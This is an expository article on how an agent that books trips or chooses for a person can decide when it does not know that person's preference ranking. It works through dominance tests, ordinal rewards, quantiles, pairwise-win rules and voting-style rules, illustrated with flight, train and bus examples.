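# Agents That Serve a Person Whose Preference Ranking They Do Not Know

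## The problem of acting on someone else's unknown ranking

Decision theory mostly studies people who choose for themselves and know what they want. The problem changes when an agent chooses for a person, because the person's ranking of the possible results, from best to worst, then determines how good the choice was. The agent might be a clerk who books a trip for a client, or a program that buys tickets for its owner. At the start, the agent does not know the person's ranking. At most, it has a probability for each ranking the person might have.

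The word "agent" can mislead because it has several senses. Philosophers of decision mostly use it for whoever has the preferences. AI researchers use it for anything that perceives and acts, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that their usage doesn't imply acting for somebody else. In the problem of the unknown ranking, the word has its commercial sense, as in "travel agent", except that this agent has no interests of its own that could conflict with the person's.

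AI systems that shop and book for people have made this an everyday problem. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may well follow this instruction by picking an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would rather have avoided but never ruled out, and the ticket may be nonrefundable. Ellis and Huang expect such gaps between instructions and preferences to persist because people often cannot put their preferences fully into words.

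### Outcomes, rankings and the numbers that stand for them

An outcome is a result of the agent's action, including everything about it that the person cares about. If the person cares only about the means of transport, "arrived by train" is an outcome, but if they also care about the price, the outcome has to include it.

A ranking puts outcomes in order and allows ties. A traveler might, for example, rank a flight first, a train second and a bus third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions for such an order. Completeness requires that, for any two outcomes, the person finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if the flight is at least as good as the train and the train at least as good as the bus, then the flight is at least as good as the bus. If there are finitely many outcomes, preferences that meet both conditions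 can be written as numbers, with a higher number for a better outcome and equal numbers for a tie.

Such an assignment of numbers is a utility function. If it expresses only a ranking, the size of the numbers means nothing. For flight, train and bus, the utilities (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) both put the flight first, the train second and the bus last, so a person described by either list would pick the same ticket from any set on offer. The gap of 98 between flight and train in the second list is arbitrary.

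Sometimes it matters how much better one outcome is than another, which is called strength of preference. A ranking leaves this out. Suppose two travellers both rank the flight first, the train second and the bus last. One finds the train almost as good as the flight and the bus dreadful, while the other loves flying and finds the train and the bus about equally dreary.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure the strength of preferences. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a standby ticket that gives a 30% chance of the flight and a 70% chance of the bus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They can have Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff rises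 until they like the two options equally. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok then gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but the proportions between the gaps are fixed. By that standard, (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) describe very different people, because the train is halfway between bus and flight in the first list and about one hundredth of the way up in the second.

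The method assumes that people value a lottery by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. With utilities (3, 2, 1), the standby ticket has an expected utility of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6, which is less than the 2 for a guaranteed train seat. With (100, 2, 1), it has 30.7, which is much more than 2. So two lists of utilities can lead to the same choice between any guaranteed outcomes but different choices when a lottery is involved.

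### A booking with three candidate rankings

Suppose an agent has to book a trip for one person and can choose a flight, a train or a bus. It has narrowed the person's preferences to three candidate rankings, each with a probability.

| Candidate ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| flight, train, bus | 0.40 |
| bus, train, flight | 0.35 |
| train, bus, flight | 0.25 |

The first row could be the ranking of a traveller in a hurry. The second could belong to someone who wants to spend as little as possible, on a route where the bus is cheaper than the flight. The third could belong to someone who dislikes airports and likes having a table to work at. The agent might get its probabilities from the bookings of similar travellers.

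These probabilities are the agent's prior belief, which it holds before learning anything about this particular person. When it gets evidence, it uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a posterior belief. It multiplies the probability of each ranking by the probability of seeing that evidence if that ranking were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the person sincerely states that they would take any land route over a flight, the probability of the first ranking falls to 0. The other two probabilities stay in the same proportion and become about 0.58 for the bus-first ranking and 0.42 for the train-first one.

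Most evidence is weaker than that. Suppose the person only grumbles about airports, and people who rank the flight first grumble half as often as the others. The three weights become 0.20, 0.35 and 0.25, which rescale to a posterior of roughly 0.25, 0.44 and 0.31. The flight-first ranking has gone from most likely to least likely, but the agent is still far from ruling it out.

Three outcomes can be ranked in six different orders even without ties, and the agent has given three of those orders a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a probability of zero stays at zero. If the person ranks train, flight, bus, the agent will never learn this, however much evidence it sees. Leaving a ranking out of the list is therefore a much stronger step than giving it a low probability.

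### From medical interviews to machines in doubt

Before economists turned to preference rankings, many of them supposed that people act on quantities of pleasure, and that a preference merely reflects which quantity is larger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto objected early in the twentieth century that nobody could measure those quantities accurately, and that social scientists should keep to comparisons. Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern later reintroduced magnitudes by using lotteries, but they started from preferences and used numbers only to represent them.

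Medicine is one field where choosing for someone whose utilities are uncertain became a computational problem. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) studied prenatal testing, where a pregnant woman can choose amniocentesis, chorionic villus sampling or no test for a chromosomal abnormality such as Down's syndrome. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more, but is more accurate and can be done earlier in the pregnancy. Clinicians had often assumed a single utility function for all patients, which led them to advise every woman over 35 to have a test. In the model the paper used, the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

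Asking each patient about every outcome was impractical. More than 70 outcomes remained even after the researchers removed those that were impossible or very rare, and people find questions about utilities hard and often answer them inconsistently. The researchers therefore treated the patient's utility function as a random variable. A database of other people's utility functions can supply the prior, which the program updates after each answer from the patient. The program recommends the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current distribution. It can end the interview without learning the whole utility function, and does so once the expected loss from the remaining uncertainty falls below a set threshold.

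Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, kept the probability distribution but objected to how the program picked its questions. The program evaluated each question as if it were the last, so it could miss two questions that are useful only together. Boutilier instead treated the whole interview, including the final decision, as a single sequential decision problem.

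The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and rewards. For a booking agent, a state could be the set of tickets still on sale, the actions could be to book or to wait a day, the transition probabilities would be the chances of a ticket selling out overnight, and the reward would be a number for the trip the person ends up taking. A solution is a policy, a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "book the train while there are seats, otherwise the bus". In Boutilier's version, the state is the person's utility function, which never changes and which the agent never observes directly. This is why the model is called "partially observable", the "PO" in the title's "POMDP". The agent can ask a question, which carries a penalty, or make a decision, which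 ends the process. Because it can't see the state, it needs a policy based on its current beliefs about the state.

Both approaches still work with numerical utilities. In *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, Weng (2011) considered a designer who knows only the order of the rewards, and used a small example to show how much can depend on made-up numbers. The example has two states. In state 1, action *a* brings a small reward and the process stays in state 1. Action *b* brings a big reward, but half the time the process moves to state 2, where the only action earns nothing and leads back to state 1. Each step of delay halves a reward's value.

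If the big reward, the small reward and no reward are 2, 1 and 0, always choosing *a* is worth 2 (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on) and always choosing *b* is worth 3.2. If they are 10, 9 and 0, *a* is worth 18 and *b* is worth 16. The order of the rewards is the same in both cases, but the best policy changes from *b* to *a*. Weng also proved that this cannot happen when the only rewards are zero and one other value. With only success and failure, for example, any positive number for success gives the same best policy. With a third level, the best policy can depend on where the middle reward lies between the other two, so somebody has to specify that.

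Russell proposed that AI in general should be designed around an objective the machine does not fully know. In what he calls the standard model, people define an objective and give it to a machine to pursue. He considers this unworkable outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and he replaces it with three principles. The machine's only aim is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. An earlier version, in Russell's 2017 conference slides, has "values" instead of "preferences" and "best" instead of "ultimate". The change to "preferences" brings the principles closer to decision theory, which defines preferences exactly. The formal version of the idea is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine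 share a goal that only the person knows.

The second principle matters when an agent that is unsure between several objectives may get more evidence about them. Such an agent may have a reason to look for that evidence or wait for it, and the booking agent, for example, can ask the traveller. An agent that instead averages the objectives, weighted by probability, and pursues the average as a fixed objective has no such reason. Russell grants that an agent can use the average when nothing can ever resolve its uncertainty. But even then, averaging requires a numerical value for each outcome under each objective, and rankings don't provide these values.

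### The order, the strengths, and whether there is an order at all

The agent's ignorance therefore has more than one part. It may not know the order of the person's preferences, which is the uncertainty in the table above. This part is the easiest to deal with, because any choice the person makes between two tickets gives some evidence about the order, and because the agent rarely needs to know the full order. If each booking is certain to lead to its outcome and the agent knows that the person likes the train best, it can book the train without knowing how the person ranks the other two.

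Even an agent that knows each candidate's attitude to lotteries does not know how strong one candidate's preferences are compared with another's. Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) explain why in *Loudness*, a technical note from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. Doubling all the numbers in one candidate's utility function leaves its preferences unchanged, including those over lotteries, but doubles that candidate's weight in an average across candidates. The probabilities cannot correct for this, because they measure how likely it is that the person is in a hurry, not whether a hurried person minds the bus more than a thrifty person minds the flight. Fallenstein and Stiennon doubt that such comparisons between hypotheses have a well-defined meaning when the agent knows only that the person's behaviour fits one set of preferences or another.

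Boutilier had noticed the difficulty too. He concedes in a footnote to the 2002 paper that averaging over utility functions makes sense only if their scales are suitably matched, and suggests that readers uneasy about this think of utility as money. Boutilier (2003) found that the average is sensitive to how the utility functions are represented, and then examined the conditions under which it gives sensible decisions. The problem resembles combining the preferences of several people, where there is also no agreed unit. But Fallenstein and Stiennon point out that an agent in doubt about one person can find out more, whereas no discovery would show which of several people with conflicting interests is "right".

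The person may also have no complete ranking. All three rows of the table assume that the person can place flight, train and bus in a single order. But a traveller may never have compared the train with the bus, or may find a cheap night on a coach and an expensive afternoon in a dining car too different to weigh against each other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that someone who has to choose between things she cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which an agent that assumes a complete order will mistake for irrationality.

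## What a known ranking settles when results are uncertain

Suppose the agent has learned that the traveller ranks the flight first, the train second and the bus third. If every booking is certain to lead to its outcome, the agent now knows enough to choose. It books the flight if there is a seat, otherwise the train, otherwise the bus, however strong or weak the traveller's preferences are.

Uncertain results are harder to handle because travellers with the same ranking can want different things. Suppose an agent must choose between a guaranteed train seat and a ticket with an even chance of the flight or the bus. If the traveller's utilities for flight, train and bus are (10, 9, 1), the train is worth 9 and the uncertain ticket 5.5, so the agent should book the train. If they are (100, 2, 1), the train is worth 2 and the uncertain ticket 50.5, so it should book the ticket. With (3, 2, 1),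 both options are worth 2. The train is the better choice only if its utility is more than halfway from the bus's to the flight's.

The ranking settles some choices between lotteries. Anyone with this ranking would choose a sure flight over a lottery that might give them something else, and would give up a sure bus for any chance of something better. The ranking also settles some less obvious choices, and an exact test identifies which ones.

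### The cumulative-probability test

One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every level of the ranking, it gives at least as high a chance of that level or better. The agent tests this by adding up each lottery's probabilities from the top of the ranking down and comparing the running totals. The numbers below come from *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (Weng, 2012), with means of transport in place of abstract levels.

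| Outcome | Ticket A: chance | Ticket B: chance | Ticket A: this or better | Ticket B: this or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| train | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| bus | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |

Ticket B dominates ticket A because it gives a slightly better chance of avoiding the bus and a much better chance of the flight. This is true even though the most likely result of B is the bus and the most likely result of A is the train. An agent that compared tickets by their most likely result would wrongly choose A for everyone with this ranking.

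A utility function fits the ranking if it gives higher-ranked outcomes higher numbers. The general claim is that one lottery has at least as high an expected utility as another under every such function exactly when it dominates the other.

To prove it, think of utility as a staircase. The traveller always gets at least the utility of the bus. Reaching the train or better adds the step from bus to train, and reaching the flight adds the step from train to flight. Expected utility is therefore

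utility of bus + (step from bus to train) × (chance of train or better) + (step from train to flight) × (chance of flight).

*From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) gives the same formula for any number of levels. With utilities (3, 2, 1), ticket B has an expected utility of 1 + 1 × 0.61 + 1 × 0.31 = 1.92, and ticket A has 1.6. Subtracting A's expected utility from B's cancels the utility of the bus and leaves 0.01 times the lower step plus 0.31 times the upper step. Both steps are positive in every utility function that fits the ranking, so B always has the higher expected utility. The same argument works for any dominating lottery, because every step then has a multiplier of zero or more.

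For the other direction, suppose a lottery fails the test at some level, meaning its rival has a better chance of reaching that level. Take a utility function that rises by 1 at that level and by very small amounts at every other level. The two expected utilities then differ by almost exactly the difference in those chances, so the rival has the higher expected utility. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) uses the extreme version, which gives 1 to every outcome at or above a target level and 0 to the rest. Its expected value is the chance of hitting the target. The proof needs the small steps because the traveller is not indifferent between outcomes on the same side of the target.

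Neither the sure train nor the gamble, an even chance of flight or bus, passes the test against the other. The train gives a higher chance of getting the train or better (1 against 0.5), but the gamble gives a higher chance of getting the flight (0.5 against 0). Some travellers with this ranking therefore prefer the train and others prefer the gamble, and the agent can't tell from the ranking which one its traveller prefers.

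*A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty* (Han, 2014) explains why the test needs only the order of outcomes. Each lottery's cumulative probabilities form a curve over the utility scale. Stretching or squeezing the scale moves the curves sideways together, so it never changes which one is lower. It does change averages, because they depend on distances along the scale. The test can't rank two lotteries whose curves cross, and Han expects that in real choices they usually will.

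The more outcomes there are, the less often a ranking alone settles which of two lotteries is better. If two lotteries over *n* outcomes are picked at random, with all lotteries equally likely, the chance that one dominates the other is 2/*n*. That is two thirds for three outcomes, a fifth for ten and 2% for a hundred. The proof takes the differences between the two lotteries' probabilities, outcome by outcome in ranked order, and arranges them in a circle. They sum to zero, and exactly one of the *n* possible starting points keeps the running total above zero until the end. The actual starting point has a 1/*n* chance of being that one, in which case one lottery dominates. By the same argument, the total has a 1/*n* chance of staying below zero until the end, in which case the other lottery dominates. Even a simple trip has far more than three possible outcomes once they include price and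 arrival time.

The test is still useful as a filter. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) builds on it for systems that must plan before they know the user's utility function. The system discards the dominated policies, and the user later picks from the rest.

### Counting rewards over a sequence of actions

Many tasks produce a series of results, as when the traveller makes a trip every week. Weng's 2011 paper handles these with an ordinal-reward decision process, a Markov decision process whose rewards are levels on an ordered scale instead of numbers. The agent cannot add the rewards for a flight and a bus, but it can count how many of each the traveller gets. A history of four trips might have the count vector (1, 3, 0), meaning one flight, three train journeys and no bus journeys.

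When results are uncertain, each policy has a vector of expected counts, one for each reward level. If later rewards matter less, they add less to the counts. The calculation works much as it does for numerical rewards. Each action adds 1 to the entry for the level it produces, and the agent then adds the discounted expected vector of the next state. To compare two policies, the agent computes running totals of each vector from the best level down, as it did with probabilities.

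This explains the reversal in Weng's two-state example, where changing the size of the rewards but not their order changed the best policy. Always choosing action *a* gives a discounted count of 2 small rewards. For action *b*, let *x* be the discounted count of big rewards. The first arrives immediately. Half the time the process returns to its starting state after one step, which contributes *x*/4, and half the time it returns after two steps, which contributes *x*/8. Then *x* = 1 + *x*/4 + *x*/8, so *x* = 1.6.

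| Discounted count | Always *a* | Always *b* |
|---|---|---|
| big reward | 0 | 1.6 |
| small reward or better | 2 | 1.6 |
| no reward or better | 2 | 2 |

Neither policy dominates. Action *b* is better if the value of the small reward is less than 80% of the way from the value of nothing to the value of the big reward, and *a* is better if it is more than 80% of the way. The small reward is at 50% if the big reward, the small reward and nothing are worth 2, 1 and 0, and at 90% if they are worth 10, 9 and 0.

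Both columns end in 2 because every policy collects one reward per step. If a task can stop early, the totals may differ. The agent then also needs to know whether a bus trip is better or worse than no trip, which the ranking of flight, train and bus does not specify.

Comparing policies by expected counts also assumes that the person doesn't care how outcomes are combined. Suppose one policy tosses a coin to choose between two flights and two bus trips, while another always gives one flight and one bus trip. Their expected counts are equal, but a traveller who can tolerate one bus trip but not two would care a great deal which policy the agent followed. Gilbert and colleagues address this by ranking whole histories and treating each one as a single outcome. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) extends the approach to people who can rank only some pairs of histories,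 for whom there are several different tests of stochastic dominance.

With or without that change, many policies remain undominated. Weng (2017) warns that their number can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. To pick one, an agent needs something besides the ranking.

### Asking for preferences between lotteries

The most direct addition is to find out how the person ranks lotteries as well as outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if this larger ranking satisfies four conditions, expected utility represents it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set the conditions out. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which now have to hold for lotteries as well as outcomes. The other two are:

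- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the person prefers.
- **Continuity:** if *q* lies between *p* and *r*, some mixture of *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*.

The travel example shows how these conditions produce strengths of preference. By continuity, the traveller likes some gamble between the flight and the bus exactly as much as a sure train. Suppose that gamble gives a 70% chance of the flight. By independence, the agent can replace the train with this gamble in any other ticket, and the traveller will not mind. Ticket B then becomes a 0.31 + 0.30 × 0.7 = 52% chance of the flight, and otherwise the bus. Every ticket reduces to a lottery between flight and bus. With only two levels, cumulative curves cannot cross, so the traveller always prefers the ticket with the higher chance of the flight.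 The sure train is equivalent to a 70% chance of the flight, which is better than the even chance, so this traveller should get the train.

Besides the ranking, the agent needs a number for every outcome between the best and the worst, which it has to get from the person, for instance by asking about lotteries. The person's preferences also have to meet the conditions, one of which is independence. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) cites experimental evidence that people systematically violate independence, most famously in the Allais paradox, where many people reverse their choice between two gambles after a change to a part that both gambles share.

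Numerical rewards are hard to avoid entirely. Weng proved in 2011 that an agent behaves as if each level had a numerical reward, even if nobody assigned one, when its comparisons of count vectors meet three conditions. The comparisons must be complete and transitive, adding the same reward to both vectors must not change the result, and an advantage that repeats often enough must outweigh any other fixed difference.

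### Beating a reference point

Weng proposes getting the numbers from a reference point, which is a benchmark lottery that the agent picks. The agent scores each option by the chance that its result is at least as good as an independent draw from the benchmark. Each outcome's number is then the chance that a draw from the benchmark is no better than that outcome.

The traveller's past trips could serve as the benchmark, with each option scored by the share of those trips that ranked no higher. If 20% were flights, 70% train journeys and 10% bus trips, the bus scores 0.1, the train 0.8 and the flight 1. The sure train (0.8) then beats the even chance of flight or bus (0.55). For another traveller, with 60% flights, 10% train journeys and 30% bus trips, the bus scores 0.3, the train 0.4 and the flight 1, so the gamble (0.65) beats the sure train (0.4).

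These numbers have a clear meaning, which made-up rewards lack. In some tasks a benchmark is easy to find. Weng suggests an acceptable path for a robot crossing dangerous ground, or the recorded games of a good human player for a program that plays a strategy game. But a benchmark is not evidence of how strong the person's preferences are, since someone may have taken the train 70% of the time because the flights were full. Weng concedes in the 2012 paper that the method replaces the difficulty of choosing rewards with the difficulty of choosing a benchmark. The same paper shows that spacing rewards evenly amounts to choosing a benchmark that gives every level the same probability.

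### Medians and other quantiles

An agent can compare lotteries without assigning numbers to outcomes by looking at a fixed point in each distribution, such as the median. The median is the level with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. Other quantiles replace one half with a different fraction. With the 5% quantile, for example, the agent looks for the highest level it can reach at least 95% of the time. Gilbert and colleagues note that web companies often judge their services this way because they care more about satisfying nearly all customers than about the average.

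Ranking lotteries by a quantile never puts a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it, but it can leave the two tied. Tickets A and B, for example, both have the train as their median. Weng suggests breaking such ties by the chance of an outcome better than the median, which is 31% for B and zero for A.

A more serious problem is that an agent using the median ignores how good or bad the other possible outcomes are. It prefers a ticket with a 51% chance of the flight and a 49% chance of the bus to a sure train, however dreadful the traveller finds the bus, but it switches to the train if the chance of the flight falls to 49%, even if the traveller would love the flight. At exactly 50%, every level from bus to flight qualifies as a median, so somebody has to decide whether the agent should cautiously use the lowest or hopefully use the highest. There is also no obvious reason to choose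 the median, and Han remarks that any other fraction, such as 0.618, would serve equally well.

An agent that compares plans by a quantile may also want to abandon its own plan partway through. In an example from Weng, again with means of transport filled in, a traveller may pass through a junction that offers two plans. Plan X gives a 52% chance of a flight and a 48% chance of a bus, while plan Y gives a 62% chance of a train and a 38% chance of a bus. At the junction, X has the better median, a flight rather than a train. From home, though, the traveller has only a 50% chance of reaching the junction, and otherwise gets a train with probability 40% and a bus with probability 60%. Over the whole trip, X gives a 54% chance of a bus, so its median is a bus, while Y gives a 49% chance of a bus, so its median is a train. The agent should therefore plan on Y at home, but will want to switch to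 X at the junction.

Gilbert and colleagues describe three responses to this. The agent can choose afresh at every point, stick to the plan it made at the start, or look for a plan that is reasonably good from every point. They have the agent stick to its initial plan, because choosing afresh can lead to a dominated result. Their algorithm finds this plan with fairly little computation. It picks a level near the middle of the ranking and computes the policy with the best chance of reaching it. If that chance is high enough, the algorithm tries a higher level, and otherwise a lower one. Each round halves the range, so a ranking with a thousand levels takes about ten rounds.

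### Which policy wins more often

Comparing two policies with each other may seem more natural than comparing each with a benchmark. The agent calculates the probability that a result of one policy would rank above an independent result of the other, and chooses the policy that is more likely to win. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a popular way to compare policies when there are no numerical rewards.

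*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) uses this rule to correct what other researchers had called cowardice in game-playing programs. In a platform game, the character can stand still or jump over a deadly gap. A program that averages numerical rewards often stands still, because a few deaths pull down the average for jumping. A program that counts wins will jump if jumping turns out better more often than worse. This rule suits a game in which the character can start again, but it may not suit a traveller, because it would swap the sure train for the 51% chance of a flight.

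The rule has a deeper problem, which is that it can go round in circles. Take nine outcomes, numbered from 1 for the worst to 9 for the best, and three policies that each lead to one of three outcomes with equal probability:

- **Policy A:** 2, 4 or 9
- **Policy B:** 1, 6 or 8
- **Policy C:** 3, 5 or 7

The outcomes of A and B can pair in nine equally likely ways. A wins 5 of the 9, because its 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, and its 9 beats all three of B's outcomes. B also beats C 5 times in 9, because its 6 beats C's 3 and 5, and its 8 beats all three of C's outcomes. C beats A 5 times in 9 as well, because its 3 beats A's 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat A's 2 and 4. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which means that whichever policy the agent chooses, another one beats it.

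The person's ranking of the nine outcomes contains no circle; one appears only when the agent extends the ranking to lotteries in this way. Brandl and Brandt call this the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. The other rules give no circle here, but their results differ. The medians are 4 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, which puts B first. If the outcomes are evenly spaced in utility, all three policies tie, because each averages 5.

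One solution, borrowed from voting theory, is to rank actions by score. Joppen and Fürnkranz score each action by its average chance of beating the other available actions. This always produces an order, but the order of two actions can depend on which others are available. Another solution is for the agent to choose between policies at random. There is always a random mixture, called a maximal lottery, that wins against every alternative at least as often as it loses.

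### Best policies without a reward function

Using the median gave the agent a plan it would later want to abandon, and counting wins could leave it with no best policy. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024) identify conditions that prevent both problems. They start from a ranking of lotteries over whole histories, which contains much more information than a ranking of outcomes, but they do not assume that numerical values underlie the ranking. A policy is optimal in their sense if, from every point the process can reach, it is at least as good as every other policy.

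They prove that an optimal policy exists if the ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency means that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it stays at least as good after the agent mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Ranking lotteries by counting wins violates transitivity, as the circle of A, B and C shows. Ranking them by the median violates consistency, because plan X ranked above plan Y at the junction but below it once the agent mixed in the chance of never getting there.

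With consistency, the agent can plan backwards. It picks the best action for each possible last decision, then for each decision before that, and so on to the start. An improvement at one point can never make the whole plan worse. A policy is therefore optimal if changing just the next action would not improve the result at any point the process can reach, including points that only other policies would lead to. The proof assumes a limited number of steps and finitely many actions and observations, but what happens next may depend on the entire history.

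Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee that some policy is best at every point. In the counterexample, the person wants a certain action used as much as possible if the process is sure to begin in one particular way, and as little as possible otherwise. At the start nobody can be sure how the process will begin, so the best plan avoids the action. If the process does begin that way, the best plan from then on uses the action, so no policy is best at both points.

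Consistency is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, because it allows a clear preference to turn into a tie after mixing. The guarantee also does not require continuity. So an optimal policy exists for some preferences that no reward function can express. For example, suppose a traveller regards being stranded overnight as unacceptable. This traveller ranks tickets with no risk of it by expected utility, puts every risky ticket below those, and compares risky tickets only by the size of the risk. The traveller may prefer the flight to the train when neither carries the risk, but is indifferent between them if each carries a 1% risk.

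In another of their examples, the person compares lotteries by one quantity and uses a second only to break ties. This satisfies independence but not continuity. Hausner showed in 1954 that if preferences meet the three conditions other than continuity, a list of numbers can represent them, with later numbers mattering only when the earlier ones tie. Shakerinava and colleagues apply this to sequences of actions and show that two numbers are enough when one outcome is infinitely worse than the rest. An agent with such preferences first makes the chance of disaster as small as possible, then collects as much reward as it can. It would still choose the flight over the train at equal risk, unlike the traveller who treats all tickets with a 1% risk alike.

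Strict priorities also have a drawback. When safety comes first, the smallest increase in risk outweighs any gain in comfort, time or money. Two real routes hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the agent would almost always choose on risk alone. Weng had rejected a similar rule for count vectors because a single flight would outweigh a hundred train journeys.

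## Choosing while several rankings are possible

Suppose the agent must book immediately and cannot ask the traveller. Each booking is certain to lead to its outcome, so the agent is uncertain only about the traveller's ranking. The probabilities are still 0.40 for flight > train > bus, 0.35 for bus > train > flight, and 0.25 for train > bus > flight. Several rules for choosing look reasonable, but they don't all lead to the same ticket.

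Philosophers have debated most of these rules while asking how to act when you don't know which moral theory is true. Each theory ranks the available actions, and the decision-maker gives each theory a probability. The formal problem is the same if candidate rankings replace the moral theories.

### Rules that need only the order

The simplest rule is to act as if the most probable ranking were the true one, so the agent books the flight. But the result depends on how finely the agent divides the candidate rankings. Suppose half of the flight-first travellers prefer an aisle seat and half prefer a window seat, and the agent splits their ranking into two with a probability of 0.20 each. The bus-first ranking, at 0.35, is now the most probable, so the agent books the bus, although it has learned nothing about how this traveller feels about buses. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About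 My Favourite Theory*, answers that two theories should count as one if the decision-maker is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. This helps only if the agent never has to pick a seat.

The agent can avoid the splitting problem by adding up the probabilities of all rankings that put the same outcome first. It then books the outcome most likely to be the traveller's favourite. This is again the flight, with a probability of 0.40, compared with 0.35 for the bus and 0.25 for the train.

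*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) objects to both rules with the example of a judge who can convict a defendant, order a retrial or acquit. The judge assigns 35% probability to a theory that ranks conviction first, then retrial, then acquittal; 34% to one that ranks retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction; and 31% to one that ranks acquittal first, then retrial, then conviction. Both rules select conviction. Yet a retrial is almost as likely to be the best option, and the judge is certain that it is at least second best. Similarly, in the travel example, no candidate ranking puts the train last, whereas the flight is last with a probability of 0.60.

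The Borda rule, named after a voting method, takes the whole ranking into account. With three outcomes, the best gets 2 points, the middle one 1 and the worst 0. The agent picks the outcome with the most expected points.

| Candidate ranking | Probability | Flight | Train | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight, train, bus | 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| bus, train, flight | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| train, bus, flight | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
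| Expected points | | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.95 |

Another option is to compare the outcomes in pairs, where an outcome wins a comparison if the traveller prefers it with probability above one half. The traveller prefers the train to the flight with probability 0.60 and to the bus with probability 0.65, so the train wins both comparisons. The Borda rule adds up these same probabilities. An outcome earns one point for each outcome below it, so the train's expected points are 0.60 + 0.65 = 1.25.

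Sometimes no outcome wins all its comparisons. Suppose the possible rankings are flight over train over bus, with probability 0.30, train over bus over flight, with probability 0.30, and bus over flight over train, with probability 0.40. The flight then beats the train by 0.70 to 0.30, the train beats the bus by 0.60 to 0.40, and the bus beats the flight by 0.70 to 0.30. The Simpson–Kramer method, which also comes from voting theory, picks the outcome whose worst defeat is the narrowest, which here is the bus.

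MacAskill and colleagues reject this method because it can respond perversely to evidence. Their example has four options, which could be a flight, a train, a bus and a hired car.

| Candidate ranking | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| flight, train, bus, car | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| car, flight, train, bus | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| car, flight, bus, train | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| train, bus, car, flight | 4/16 | 4/20 |
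| bus, car, train, flight | 1/16 | 5/20 |

At first the agent picks the car, whose worst defeat is 10/16 to 6/16, against the bus. It then gets evidence for the ranking in the last row, which places the car above the train. The car now loses to the bus by 14/20 to 6/20, while the train's worst defeat is only 11/20 to 9/20, so the agent switches to the train even though the new evidence suggests that the traveller prefers the car. Hervé Moulin proved that every rule that always picks the pairwise winner, when there is one, fails in this way in some cases. Under the Borda rule, the same evidence moves the choice from the flight to the car, which the ranking that gained probability places above the flight.

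### Minimax regret and expected utility

The remaining rules require numerical utilities. Each candidate's best outcome has a utility of 1, its worst 0, and its middle one *m*, which is between 0 and 1.

An agent that has no probabilities for the candidates can use minimax regret. A ticket's regret under one candidate is how far it falls short of that candidate's best ticket, and the agent picks the ticket whose largest regret is smallest. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes the largest regret as what the agent would suffer if an adversary could choose the user's utility function. The flight and the bus each have a largest regret of 1, because each comes last under some candidate. The train's largest regret is 1 − *m*, so the agent books the train.

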